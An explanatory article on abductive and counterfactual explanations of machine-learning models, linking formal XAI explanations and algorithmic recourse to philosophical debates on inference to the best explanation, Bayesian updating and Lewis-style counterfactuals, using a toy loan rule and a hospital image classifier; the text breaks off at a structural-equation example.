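# Abductive and counterfactual explanations of AI systems

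## What do abductive and counterfactual explanations say about an AI system?

An abductive explanation is reached by reasoning back from an observation to whatever would best account for it, as a doctor reasons from symptoms to a disease. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for an event to turn out otherwise. Philosophers studied both forms of reasoning long before computer scientists used them to explain the outputs of machine-learning systems. In a typical example, from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000.

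### Models, features and a small lender

A model is a function that maps an input to an output. Its developers fit the function to data instead of writing it line by line. A classifier is a model whose output is one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". A feature is a variable in the input, such as income or the presence of a certain word in a text. An instance is one particular input together with the output the model gives it, such as a loan application and its refusal.

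A hypothetical lender uses a model with three yes-or-no features: steady income, clean repayment record, and guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the applicant does not). The lender approves an applicant if (steady income AND clean repayment record) OR guarantor. This rule has the same logical form as an example in Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. A model fitted to real data would be far larger, but this one allows only eight kinds of applicant, so a reader can check every claim by hand.

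| Steady income | Clean repayment record | Guarantor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse (applicant B) |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse (applicant A) |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | approve |

Applicant A has a steady income but neither a clean record nor a guarantor. Applicant B has none of the three. The lender refuses both, and both are likely to ask why they were refused and what would have changed the decision.

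Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, have an invented mortgage applicant called Alice ask the same two questions. "Your credit score was too low" may answer why she was turned down, but it doesn't tell her what to do next. A counterfactual gives her something to aim at but, in their view, does not explicitly answer the "why". Wachter and colleagues, however, list understanding why a decision was reached among the purposes that counterfactuals can serve.

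Even with three features, it is easy to explain a refusal wrongly. B might blame his refusal on his lack of a steady income, but a steady income alone would put him in A's position, and the lender refuses A. A can see that her steady income was not enough to get her the loan, but it is less obvious whether it belongs in an explanation of her refusal.

### When the formula is available

Everything about this lender is visible, but A's question is still unanswered. The rule covers every possible applicant, whereas she wants to know what about her own case led to the refusal.

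Large models make this problem worse. In October 2026 the French company Mistral published the weights of a model with a trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The weights are the numbers that determine what the function computes, so in a sense anyone can download the formula, but reading them at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. Philosophers call this problem epistemic opacity. Under the characterisation in *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026), even a fully disclosed process is opaque if it cannot be followed step by step from a known input to a known output in time to be of use to the person responsible for the decision.

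The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view in a judgment of February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her credit automatically. EU data protection law gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step of the computation satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It added that the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

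A short explanation leaves out most of the formula, and what remains may be wrong. According to the Viennese court that referred the case, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave the woman showed her to have very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had classed her as not creditworthy. Even a clear explanation can lack both what researchers call faithfulness (how well it reflects what produced the model's output) and simulatability (how well it lets someone predict the model's outputs on new inputs).

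### Three meanings of "abductive"

Suppose a journalist who has never seen the lender's rule learns that the lender refused A. She is surprised, because A has a steady income. She wonders whether the lender requires a guarantor. If it did, the refusal would be expected, so she has some reason to suspect that it does.

Her reasoning follows the pattern for which the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word "abduction". For Peirce, as Igor Douven explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, abduction belongs to the stage of inquiry at which people form hypotheses. They then use deduction to draw testable consequences from a hypothesis, and induction to judge it by the test results. In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out a difficulty with this account. The journalist must already have thought of the guarantor hypothesis before she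 can reason that it would explain the refusal, so the inference cannot have given her the idea. Frankfurt considered, and in the end rejected, a reading on which Peirce's abduction selects which hypotheses deserve a test, but on either reading the result is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Most philosophers now use "abduction" to mean what Gilbert Harman in 1965 named inference to the best explanation. In a passage from Harman quoted in *Inferring and Explaining*, a person concludes that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other. Philosophers have long disputed what exactly this rule should be and whether anyone should trust it. Harman's sense differs from Peirce's in that the person commits to the hypothesis. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) calls raising a hypothesis without committing to it "weak abduction"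 and inferring the best one "strong abduction". The two fit together in practice, and Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a single process in which a person observes something unexpected, generates hypotheses, judges how plausible they are and selects the best.

Both kinds of abduction can lead to false conclusions. Suppose the journalist also learns that B was refused, and considers two hypotheses, that the lender always requires a guarantor and that it always requires a clean repayment record. Either would explain both refusals, but neither is true. The lender approves people with a steady income and a clean record but no guarantor, and it also approves people with only a guarantor. Because the true rule isn't among her hypotheses, she will be wrong whichever one she judges the better explanation.

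New information can also overturn a conclusion that was reasonable at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (Douven, 2011) gives the example of Tim and Harry, who ended their friendship after a terrible row. Someone sees them jogging together, and the best explanation seems to be that they have made up. She then learns that they are former business partners who still have financial matters to settle. Her conclusion no longer seems warranted, although the original evidence hasn't changed.

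In computer science, "abductive explanation" has a technical meaning that avoids this weakness. A formal abductive explanation, or AXp, is a minimal set of features whose present values guarantee the model's output whatever values the other features take, so learning more about those other features cannot overturn it. The term comes from a branch of logic in which abduction means finding hypotheses that are consistent with a background theory and, together with it, logically entail an observation. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applied this idea to machine learning. It treats the model, written as a set of constraints, as the theory, the prediction as the observation, and the feature values of the instance as the candidate hypotheses. A solver, a program that checks whether one statement follows from others, then searches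 for a set of feature values that, together with the model, entails the prediction but would not if any value were removed.

A's case differs from the journalist's in two ways. The candidate hypotheses are not in doubt, since A's feature values are written on her application form, and whoever computes the AXp has the whole model. The AXp is therefore a deduction and involves no guessing. It would identify which of A's three entries, kept as they are, are enough to force the refusal.

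The definition of an AXp also leaves out choosing the best of several rival explanations, which was central to Harman's account. One example in the 2018 paper is a function of two whole numbers that outputs 2 if both are zero or less, and 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2), the output is 1, and either number alone guarantees it. There are therefore two AXps, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

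Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, complain that research on intelligent systems invokes abduction but makes little use of the idea. They reconstruct Peirce's full conception of abduction as an activity extended in time, which starts from a surprise, moves through candidate explanations and judgments of their plausibility, and ends in a tentative preference that further inquiry may overturn. An AXp keeps very little of this. But its guarantee requires a complete description of the model in a form the solver can handle, and for many systems nobody has one. Verma and colleagues mention an image classifier that labelled a husky as a wolf because there was snow in the background. Anyone who reaches such a diagnosis by watching what a model does, without analysing the whole function, is making an inference to the best explanation, and may never have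 considered the true one.

### The model and the world

The term "counterfactual" is also ambiguous. A counterfactual statement can describe what the model would output on another input, or what would happen if the person changed.

If the entry for A's repayment record is changed from "no" to "yes" and the other two are left alone, the rule yields "approve". Anyone who has the rule can check this. But A might still not get a loan if she set about repairing her record, because the repair takes time. She might lose her steady income in the meantime, or the lender might adopt a new rule before she reapplies. Verma and colleagues state that a counterfactual secures the desired outcome later only if the classifier has not changed.

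Wachter and colleagues meant counterfactual explanations to describe the model. By their definition, such an explanation states which values led to a score and what the score would have been if those values had been different and all other variables had stayed the same. They compare this to describing what someone believes. Someone might trust a man more because they think he is a Capricorn, and would trust him less if they learned he was not. This accurately describes the person's belief without implying anything about whether Capricorns are honest. Similarly, a counterfactual about the lender's rule is not evidence that applicants with guarantors are more likely to repay.

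Causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments and policies, deals with counterfactuals about the world. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares it with explainable AI, using hiring as one example. Causal inference can address whether race affects the chance of an interview. A counterfactual explanation describes the model, for example by stating that it would class a candidate as "invited" instead of "rejected" if her résumé listed Python and AI. In causal inference, researchers choose the "if" beforehand and estimate what follows from it, whereas in explainable AI the outcome is chosen and an algorithm searches for an "if" that produces it.

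The evidence for counterfactuals about models also differs from the evidence for counterfactuals about the world. Researchers can test a counterfactual about a model by running the model on the altered input. In the world, nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so researchers rely on averages over groups and on assumptions, such as that no unmeasured factor influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Counterfactuals about models are easy to test and certain by comparison, which may be part of why people are tempted to read more into them than they contain.

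Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that a counterfactual can be correct about a model and still overstate what a person needs to do. Their imaginary bank approves a loan when the applicant's salary plus five times her bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. If only one entry changes, she needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000, and both statements are correct about the model. But suppose that people in her position save 30 per cent of what they earn. A rise to $85,000 then adds $3,000 to her balance, and the two changes together bring her score to exactly $225,000. If she took the salary counterfactual as advice, she would seek a rise of $25,000 when $10,000 would be enough.

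A counterfactual explanation can also suggest a change that doesn't improve the prediction. In the paper's second example, a farming team is told that a higher rice paddy would improve the predicted yield. But temperature falls by about one degree Celsius for every hundred metres of elevation, and once the temperature entry changes too, the prediction may not change at all.

Karimi and colleagues therefore treat an action as an intervention, in which someone sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and the variables that depend on it change as a result. They study recourse, the actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. They write that a counterfactual explanation informs people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there".

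People tend to read a correct counterfactual as a statement about their own future. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a 32-year-old who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in her account and learns that she would have got a loan with $14,000 in her account. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that the higher income will not count against her and that the model treats a 34-year-old as it treats a 32-year-old, but the explanation covered neither point. She will get the loan if the bank's model is well-behaved, but if it is irregular she may reach $14,000 and be refused again, and she cannot tell beforehand which kind the bank uses.

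### From Peirce to machine learning

Peirce worked on abduction for more than fifty years, and for much of that time called it "hypothetic inference". Harman's 1965 paper gave the modern version its name. Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 developed the best-known account of counterfactuals. Roughly, it evaluates a counterfactual by considering the possible worlds most like the actual one in which the "if" part is true. Shmueli and colleagues credit Lewis with the first formal treatment, although Stalnaker's came five years earlier. Sources also differ on who introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning. Verma and colleagues trace them to Wachter and colleagues in 2017, while Shmueli and colleagues point to a 2014 paper by David Martens and Foster Provost, who explained why a classifier had labelled a website as adult content by finding words whose absence would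 have changed the label. The AXp comes from two lines of work. In 2018 Shih, Choi and Darwiche proposed prime-implicant explanations for a restricted family of yes-or-no classifiers. According to a footnote in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), independent work by Ignatiev and colleagues extended the idea to classifiers in general and tied it to abduction. In 2019 Berk Ustun and colleagues turned from explanation to recourse, and excluded recommendations that would require applicants to become younger or change their race.

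## When does explaining the evidence best make a hypothesis credible?

In a 1903 lecture at Harvard, Peirce stated the journalist's pattern of reasoning as a schema: if a hypothesis A would make a surprising fact C "a matter of course", there is reason to suspect that A is true.

This conclusion has to be weak, because hypotheses that contradict each other can all fit the schema. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) gives an example from chemistry. A burning object goes out in a vacuum. This is unsurprising if burning is a reaction with oxygen, as Lavoisier held. It is also unsurprising if burning objects release a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, since a vacuum contains no air to receive it. Peirce's schema gives a reason to suspect that each hypothesis is true, so anyone who wants to believe one of them needs some other way to choose.

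The same problem arises with models. Suppose a hospital's image classifier sometimes labels healthy tissue as diseased. Half of the hospital's scans come from an old scanner and half from a new one. One engineer suspects the classifier relies on marks that the old scanner leaves on its images. Another suspects it relies on the texture of the tissue, and that some healthy tissue looks diseased. Either hypothesis would explain the errors.

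### Three versions of the rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abduction, revised in June 2025, sets out three rules that someone in this position might follow:

- Infer that the candidate that best explains the evidence is true.
- Infer this only if the best candidate is also a good enough explanation.
- Infer only that the best candidate is closer to the truth than its rivals.

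Textbooks usually give the first rule in the list, which is close to Harman's. It draws an absolute conclusion from a comparison. For example, if the scanner-marks hypothesis explains the errors better than the texture hypothesis, then under this rule the scanner-marks hypothesis is true. Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton strengthened the premise by proposing the "good enough" condition, but nobody has supplied a criterion for meeting it. Theo Kuipers proposed the rule about closeness to the truth, which weakens the conclusion so that it is also a comparison. All three rules assume that people can tell which explanation is best.

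### Virtues and loveliness

Most philosophers who defend such rules judge explanations by their explanatory virtues, the qualities that make one explanation better than another. Dellsén lists five common ones. Scope is the number of different phenomena a hypothesis would explain, and parsimony is how few new things it posits. Unification is how much it connects phenomena that seemed unrelated. Plausibility is how well it fits what people already know, and analogy is how closely it resembles explanations they already accept.

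Other philosophers add testability and elegance, but these may make a hypothesis more useful without making it more likely to be true. A testable hypothesis is easier to check, but it may well be false. Two wordings of the same theory must be equally probable, even if one is more elegant.

Scope is more plausibly a sign of truth. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally probable and explain one finding equally well, but only one explains a second finding. The hypothesis with the wider scope ends up more probable whenever it makes the second finding more probable, given the first, than its rival does. Darwin's theory explains both why regions separated by oceans have different species and why a human hand resembles a bat's wing. The theory that God made each species for its own region explains only the geography, and on that theory the geography gives no reason to expect the anatomy. The findings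 have to be of different kinds for wider scope to help much. After a thousand black ravens, almost any hypothesis makes another black one probable, so explaining it adds little support.

Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of inference to the best explanation, denies that anyone is obliged to assign probabilities in this way, and the axioms of probability don't require it. But someone who refused would have to hold that hand and wing are just as likely to resemble each other if God made the species separately as if they share an ancestor.

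Parsimony is harder to defend. If two theories are identical except that one posits an extra entity, the simpler one is at least as probable, because it is true whenever the other is, but competing theories rarely differ only in this way. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, called parsimony a "very dangerous implement" in biology. Dellsén concludes that whether parsimony indicates truth depends on what people already know about the kind of explanation a phenomenon is likely to have. For example, if a classifier relies on many weak cues, an explanation that cites only one would be simple but wrong. Experiments have also found that people can badly overestimate how probable simple explanations are.

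Lipton, whose 1991 book did most to develop Harman's idea, distinguished the likeliest explanation, which is the most probable given the evidence, from the loveliest, which would, if true, provide the most understanding. "Something in the images misleads the classifier" is very likely but explains almost nothing. The hypothesis that a saboteur planted each of the classifier's errors would explain them all but is unlikely. Lipton needed the distinction because "infer the likeliest explanation" is empty advice, equivalent to "believe what is probably true". His substantive claim was that an explanation's loveliness is a guide to its likeliness.

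Lipton also named the obvious objection after Voltaire, who mocked the idea that ours is the best of all possible worlds: why should the explanation that would give the most understanding be the true one? Cabrera notes in *Inference to the Best Explanation* that Lipton counted Newtonian mechanics among the loveliest explanations in science, though physicists have replaced it.

An example from the philosopher Elliott suggests that loveliness alone is a poor guide to credibility. One explanation of how light from very distant stars reaches the Earth is that the universe is 13.8 billion years old and light has always travelled at the same speed. Another is that the universe is at most 10,000 years old and light used to travel much faster. Either explanation, if true, would make the starlight perfectly comprehensible, but the first is more plausible because only an older universe fits the rest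 of what astronomers know.

### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen's most influential objection, published in 1989, applies even to people who always rank explanations correctly. They can rank only the explanations they have thought of, and if the truth is not among these, the one they rank first will be "the best of a bad lot". The journalist was in this position with her two hypotheses about the lender. Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann were in the same position with heredity. Each defended a false theory, and the chromosome theory, which explains heredity better, arrived only in the early twentieth century.

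One remedy is to add the hypothesis that none of the other candidates is true, so that the list covers every possibility. But this hypothesis makes no definite predictions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so it will rank low as an explanation even when it is true.

Lipton argued that the objection undermines itself. Scientists rank theories using background theories, so if their rankings are reliable, those background theories must be mostly true. Scientists reached the background theories by earlier inferences of the same kind, so they must also be good at thinking of true theories. Dellsén answers that a ranking can be reliable relative to what people believe at the time, just as a logician can reason correctly from false premises. Geologists ranked Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift below the theory that the continents are fixed, because the geophysics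 they accepted implied that continents could not move as fast as he claimed. By the late 1950s the geophysics had changed, and geologists changed their ranking as a result.

Background knowledge lets people dismiss most conceivable explanations at once, and Cabrera thinks this greatly weakens van Fraassen's objection. He admits that such knowledge sometimes leads them to dismiss the right one. For about 20 years, most physicists rejected Einstein's 1905 hypothesis that light consists of particles, because they thought only waves could explain refraction and interference.

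Requiring the best explanation to be good enough does not solve the problem either, since scientists who accepted theories that later proved false presumably thought them good enough. Dellsén proposes a more demanding procedure called explanatory consolidation. People accept the leading hypothesis provisionally, gather more evidence and try hard to think of something better. The longer they fail, the more plausible it becomes that nothing better exists. Where several good explanations remain, he recommends inferring only what they have in common. Biologists disagree about which nucleic acid life began with, but under each of the leading hypotheses, it began with some nucleic acid. Engineers who could not tell whether the classifier relies on the old scanner's marks or its contrast settings could still conclude that it relies on something about the scanner.

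Kuipers's rule avoids the objection, because a false hypothesis can still be closer to the truth than its rivals. But the rule's conclusion may be too weak to act on. A hospital deciding whether to keep using the classifier needs to know more than which of two hypotheses is closer to the truth.

### Is a better explanation less probable?

Van Fraassen also argued that a better explanation must be more informative, and that a more informative theory cannot be more likely to be true because it can be false in more ways. For example, "the classifier reads marks that a crack in the old scanner's glass leaves in the top left corner" explains more than "the classifier reads scanner marks", but it cannot be more probable, because the shorter claim is true whenever the longer one is.

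The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this holds only where one theory adds something to the other. Neither the marks hypothesis nor the texture hypothesis contains the other, so logic alone doesn't settle which is more probable. Physicists generally regard special relativity as a better explanation than Lorentz's ether theory, which makes the same predictions, yet special relativity has no obvious extra ways to be false. The objection still supports a warning against embellishing an explanation to make it more satisfying. Precision, scope and a detailed mechanism all add content to a hypothesis, as Cabrera observes, and adding content to a hypothesis can only make it less likely to be true.

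### Explanation and Bayes' rule

The standard theory of how evidence should change probabilities does not use the concept of explanation. A Bayesian starts with a prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the new evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the overall probability of the evidence, which is the sum of these products over all the hypotheses. The result is the hypothesis's new probability, or posterior.

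Suppose the engineers rule out every hypothesis except scanner marks and tissue texture, and give each a prior of 0.5. They then look at one misdiagnosed image and find that it came from the old scanner. If the classifier reads texture, the scanner makes no difference, so the likelihood is 0.5. If it reads scanner marks, they expect the old scanner somewhat more often and put the likelihood at 0.6.

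| Hypothesis | Prior × likelihood | Posterior by Bayes' rule | Posterior with a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner marks | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.55 = 0.545 | 0.40 / 0.65 = 0.615 |
| Tissue texture | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.55 = 0.455 | 0.25 / 0.65 = 0.385 |

In the last column, explanation gets extra weight. Van Fraassen sketched a bonus for the best explanation in order to reject it, and Igor Douven has since made the idea precise and defended it. Dellsén presents a form of Douven's rule in which the hypothesis that best explains the evidence gets the bonus before the division, so the posteriors still add up to 1.

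It is not obvious what could justify the extra 0.07. The likelihood of 0.6 already reflects how much less surprising the marks hypothesis makes the old-scanner image. William Roche and Elliott Sober argued in 2013 that, in general, once people have taken the evidence into account, learning that a hypothesis would explain it gives them no further reason to believe the hypothesis. If classifiers often turn out to rely on scanner marks, that is a good reason to favour the hypothesis, but it belongs in the prior. Had the engineers started at 0.571 instead of 0.5, Bayes' rule would have taken them to 0.615 without any bonus.

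Lipton recommended something like this. He thought Bayesians should also be "explanationists", who let simplicity, unification and similar considerations help them set priors and likelihoods. Samir Okasha's example of a doctor shows how the two ways of thinking can coincide. The doctor thinks a torn ligament explains a child's symptoms better than a pulled muscle, because children rarely pull muscles (which concerns the priors) and the symptoms are just what a torn ligament would produce (which concerns the likelihoods).

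This avoids any conflict with Bayes' rule but leaves open how much weight explanatory merit should get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a neighbour who, for no reason, assigns the best explanations even higher priors than an explanationist does. Mainstream Bayesianism permits this, and it is unclear what Lipton would have the neighbour do differently.

Dellsén thinks that judging explanations can replace Bayesian calculation, but only for comparing hypotheses. The engineers' 0.545 depended on ruling out all but two hypotheses. If they instead gave those two a prior of 0.4 each, they could reserve 0.2 for a hypothesis they haven't thought of that would have made the old-scanner image certain. The marks hypothesis would then have a probability of 0.375, but it would still be 1.2 times as probable as the texture hypothesis. A bad lot therefore makes the absolute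 probability wrong without affecting the comparison.

### The Dutch book

Giving the best explanation extra probability, beyond what the correct priors and likelihoods support, contradicts Bayes' rule, and van Fraassen argued that this makes it irrational. He relied on David Lewis's dynamic Dutch book argument, in which a person accepts a series of bets that each seem fair to her at the time but together guarantee her a loss.

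We can construct one from the classifier's numbers. Before seeing the image, an engineer who follows the bonus rule gives the marks hypothesis a probability of 0.545 conditional on the image coming from the old scanner. She therefore thinks £54.55 is a fair price at which to sell a ticket that pays £100 if the marks hypothesis is true. The sale is cancelled if the image comes from the new scanner. If the image comes from the old scanner, her probability rises to 0.615, and she thinks it fair to buy the ticket back for £61.54. She has then lost £6.99 whichever hypothesis is true.

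A bookmaker can make her lose in the other case too. Beforehand, he sells her a ticket for £3.85 that pays £6.99 if the image comes from the old scanner. This price also seems fair to her, because she gives that outcome a probability of 0.55. She now loses £3.85 whatever happens.

Few people meet such a bookmaker, and Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms pointed out that a loss in one respect may be worth accepting for a gain in another. Douven looked for such a gain in computer simulations in which artificial agents toss a coin repeatedly to work out its bias. The bonus goes to the hypothesis closest to the observed frequency. After 681 heads in 1,000 tosses, for example, it goes to a bias of 70 per cent if the candidates are ten percentage points apart. Agents who use the bonus tend to give the true hypothesis a probability above a high threshold, such as 0.9, sooner than agents who use Bayes'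 rule, but they also more often give a high probability to a false hypothesis.

The engineers would face the same trade-off. Suppose that every misdiagnosed image they examine comes from the old scanner. The probability of the marks hypothesis passes 0.9 at the thirteenth image under Bayes' rule, and at the sixth under the rule with a bonus of 0.1. But if the classifier actually relies on texture, six old-scanner images in a row will occur by chance once in 64 attempts, and thirteen in a row only once in 8,192.

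Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, accepts that Bayes' rule is on average somewhat more accurate, but argues that the best balance between speed and accuracy depends on the situation. People can adjust the size of the bonus to suit the situation, whereas Bayes' rule has nothing similar to adjust. This is the most promising justification for the bonus, since a hospital might accept some false alarms to get an earlier warning about a dangerous classifier. But the hospital could also get that earlier warning by using Bayes' rule and acting at a probability lower than 0.9. After six old-scanner images, Bayes' rule already gives the marks hypothesis a probability of about 0.75.

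Dellsén doubts that the results for coins extend to ordinary science. With a coin, it is clear which hypothesis explains the tosses best, and another toss is always available to correct a mistake, but scientists often have neither advantage. Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, rejects the bonus. He answers Douven with practical and purely epistemic arguments, and concludes that Bayes' rule is the only rational way to respond to evidence.

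### Can abduction vouch for itself?

Even people who use explanatory quality only to set their priors need some reason to think that good explanations tend to be true. Richard Boyd offered one in the 1980s. Scientists rely on accepted theories when they design experiments, assess data and choose between hypotheses, and their methods work very well. Boyd argued that the best explanation of this success is that the accepted theories are at least approximately true. Since scientists reached most of those theories by abduction, he concluded that abduction is reliable.

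Critics, including Larry Laudan and Arthur Fine, objected that Boyd's argument is circular because it is itself an inference to the best explanation. Stathis Psillos replied by distinguishing two kinds of circularity. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises, which is always a fault. It is rule-circular if it uses the rule whose reliability it supports. Psillos holds that rule-circularity can be harmless, provided that using the rule does not guarantee the conclusion that the rule is reliable. He thinks Boyd's argument meets this condition because some other explanation of scientific success might have turned out to be the best.

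In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douven tests this reply on an absurd rule, inference to the worst explanation. People who followed it would end up with terrible theories. They could then argue that the rule's reliability is surely the worst explanation of this failure, and infer, by the same rule, that it is reliable. Psillos excludes this argument by also requiring that nobody have reason to doubt the rule in the first place. But people have reached falsehoods by abduction too, and nobody has said how many it would take to make doubt reasonable. Psillos also allows that Boyd's argument may only reassure people who already trust abduction.

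A simpler defence of abduction is to count its successes. When nineteenth-century astronomers saw Uranus stray from its predicted orbit, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each inferred an unseen planet, and observers soon found Neptune. Each such success supports the reliability of abduction in the way that each black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black, so the argument does not depend on abduction. But a fair count must include failures. Leverrier also inferred an unseen planet from an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but no such planet exists, and Einstein explained the anomaly in 1915 with general relativity. Cabrera, following Sober, warns that people remember the grand unifying theories that succeeded and forget the equally attractive ones that scientists abandoned. He knew of no detailed study that had counted both.

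### Norton's complaint

A track record is informative only if the inferences in it are of the same kind. Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, argues that inferences to the best explanation have little in common. Philosophers disagree about what an explanation is. Some think it derives an event from a law of nature, others that it cites a cause or unifies different facts. Norton complains that attempts to say what makes one explanation better than another replace one vague notion with several. Paul Thagard proposed three criteria: explaining more classes of facts, simplicity, and analogy. He could not say exactly how to count classes of facts, or what to do when the criteria conflict. Lipton's notion of loveliness likewise became a list of virtues without exact definitions.

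Lipton replied to this sort of complaint that people may recognise good explanations without being able to say what makes them good, just as they understand their own language without being able to state its grammar. This is a fair defence of the practice, but it gives two engineers no way to settle a disagreement about which explanation is better.

Norton finds two steps in scientists' actual arguments, neither of which needs a special notion of explanation. First, scientists show that the rival hypotheses contradict the evidence or depend on unsupported assumptions. Then they assume, often without saying so, that nobody could come up with a better hypothesis than the one that remains. Norton considers this second step the weaker one, for much the same reason as van Fraassen. All the support comes from facts about the particular case, so someone who knows only that a hypothesis is the best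 explanation cannot tell whether to believe it.

Lipton's main example of inference to the best explanation is Ignaz Semmelweis's investigation of childbed fever in a Vienna maternity hospital in the 1840s. Far more women were dying in the division where doctors and students delivered babies after performing autopsies than in the other division. Semmelweis guessed that the doctors and students carried material from the corpses on their hands. He made them disinfect their hands, and the excess deaths stopped. Norton points out that Semmelweis changed one thing and observed the difference it made, a method that John Stuart Mill described without any appeal to explanatory virtues. The engineers could do the same by erasing the scanner marks from the misdiagnosed images and running the classifier again. If the errors disappeared, that would be a better reason to blame the marks than any comparison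 of virtues could give.

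## What makes a counterfactual true, and when does it explain?

Erasing the scanner marks and running the classifier again would test a counterfactual: if the marks had been absent, the classifier would have labelled the tissue healthy. Most counterfactuals concern events that nobody can rerun, and it is hard to say what would make one of them true.

Nelson Goodman described the difficulty in 1947. Someone has a match that she never strikes. It seems true that if she had struck it, it would have lit, but this assumes that the match is dry, that there is oxygen in the room, and much else. We cannot assume all the actual facts, because one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman pointed out that it is circular to keep only the facts that would still have held if she had struck it, because picking them out relies on other counterfactuals.

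### Closest worlds

Stalnaker and Lewis analyzed counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On their account, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in all the closest worlds where its "if" part holds.

We can treat the eight kinds of applicant in the lender's table as a small set of worlds. Ignatiev and colleagues measure closeness by counting the features that differ, so the closest world in which A has a clean repayment record is the one where her other two entries stay the same. The lender approves her there, so "if A had had a clean record, the lender would have approved her" is true. Adding "and no steady income" to the "if" part makes the counterfactual false. This could not happen if the "then" part of a true counterfactual had to hold in every world where its "if" part holds, and Stalnaker and Lewis designed their account to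 allow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), some philosophers still defend the stricter rule, arguing that mentioning a new possibility changes which worlds are relevant to the conversation.

Which world is closest depends on the standard of similarity. Consider the claim that if the lender had approved B, B would have had a guarantor. If every entry counts equally, the claim is true, because B needs only one change to be approved with a guarantor and two to be approved without one. But if the guarantor entry should count three times as much as the others because guarantors are hard to find, the closest approval is the one where B has a steady income and a clean record, and the claim is false. The lender's rule doesn't settle which standard is right. Designers of algorithms that search for counterfactual explanations make the same choice when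 they define the distance between two inputs.

In ordinary conversation, the standard for judging a counterfactual changes with the topic. Quine observed that we could say Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in charge during the Korean War, or that he would have used catapults. The bomb seems right when people are discussing his brutality, and catapults when they are discussing his weapons. Lewis accepted this because he thought counterfactuals and similarity were vague in the same way.

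Kit Fine raised a more serious problem in 1975. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles, and never pressed it. If he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world devastated by war, so Lewis's account seems to imply that there would have been no war. Lewis replied in 1979 with a ranking of what matters to closeness, from most to least important:

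1. avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature
2. maximising the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly
3. avoiding even small violations of the laws
4. approximate similarity in particular facts, which matters little or not at all.

The short circuit requires an extra small violation of the laws, and events afterwards are only approximately similar to those in the actual world. The world with the war is therefore closer to the actual one.

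An example from Sidney Morgenbesser is a problem for this ranking. You decline to bet on a coin, and it lands heads. It seems true that if you had bet on heads, you would have won. This assumes the toss would have had the same result, but that result is the kind of particular fact to which Lewis's ranking gives almost no weight. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, proposes that a fact shared by two worlds makes them closer only if it has the same explanation in both. The coin's landing heads has the same explanation whether or not you bet, so it makes the worlds closer. The absence of war does not, because in one world it is explained by nobody pressing the button and in the other by a circuit failing. The proposal handles both examples well, but if explanation determines which counterfactuals are true, defining explanation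 in terms of counterfactuals would be circular.

### Abduction, action and prediction

The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaces similarity with a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its direct causes. He calls his account "structural", after the structural equation models that econometricians developed in the 1940s and 1950s.

An example in Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), *Causal Inference in Statistics*, concerns a student called Joe, whose homework depends partly on how much encouragement he gets, and whose exam score depends on both. The University of Lübeck's *Counterfactuals*, a set of lecture slides, uses these equations:

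- homework = 0.5 × encouragement + other influences on homework
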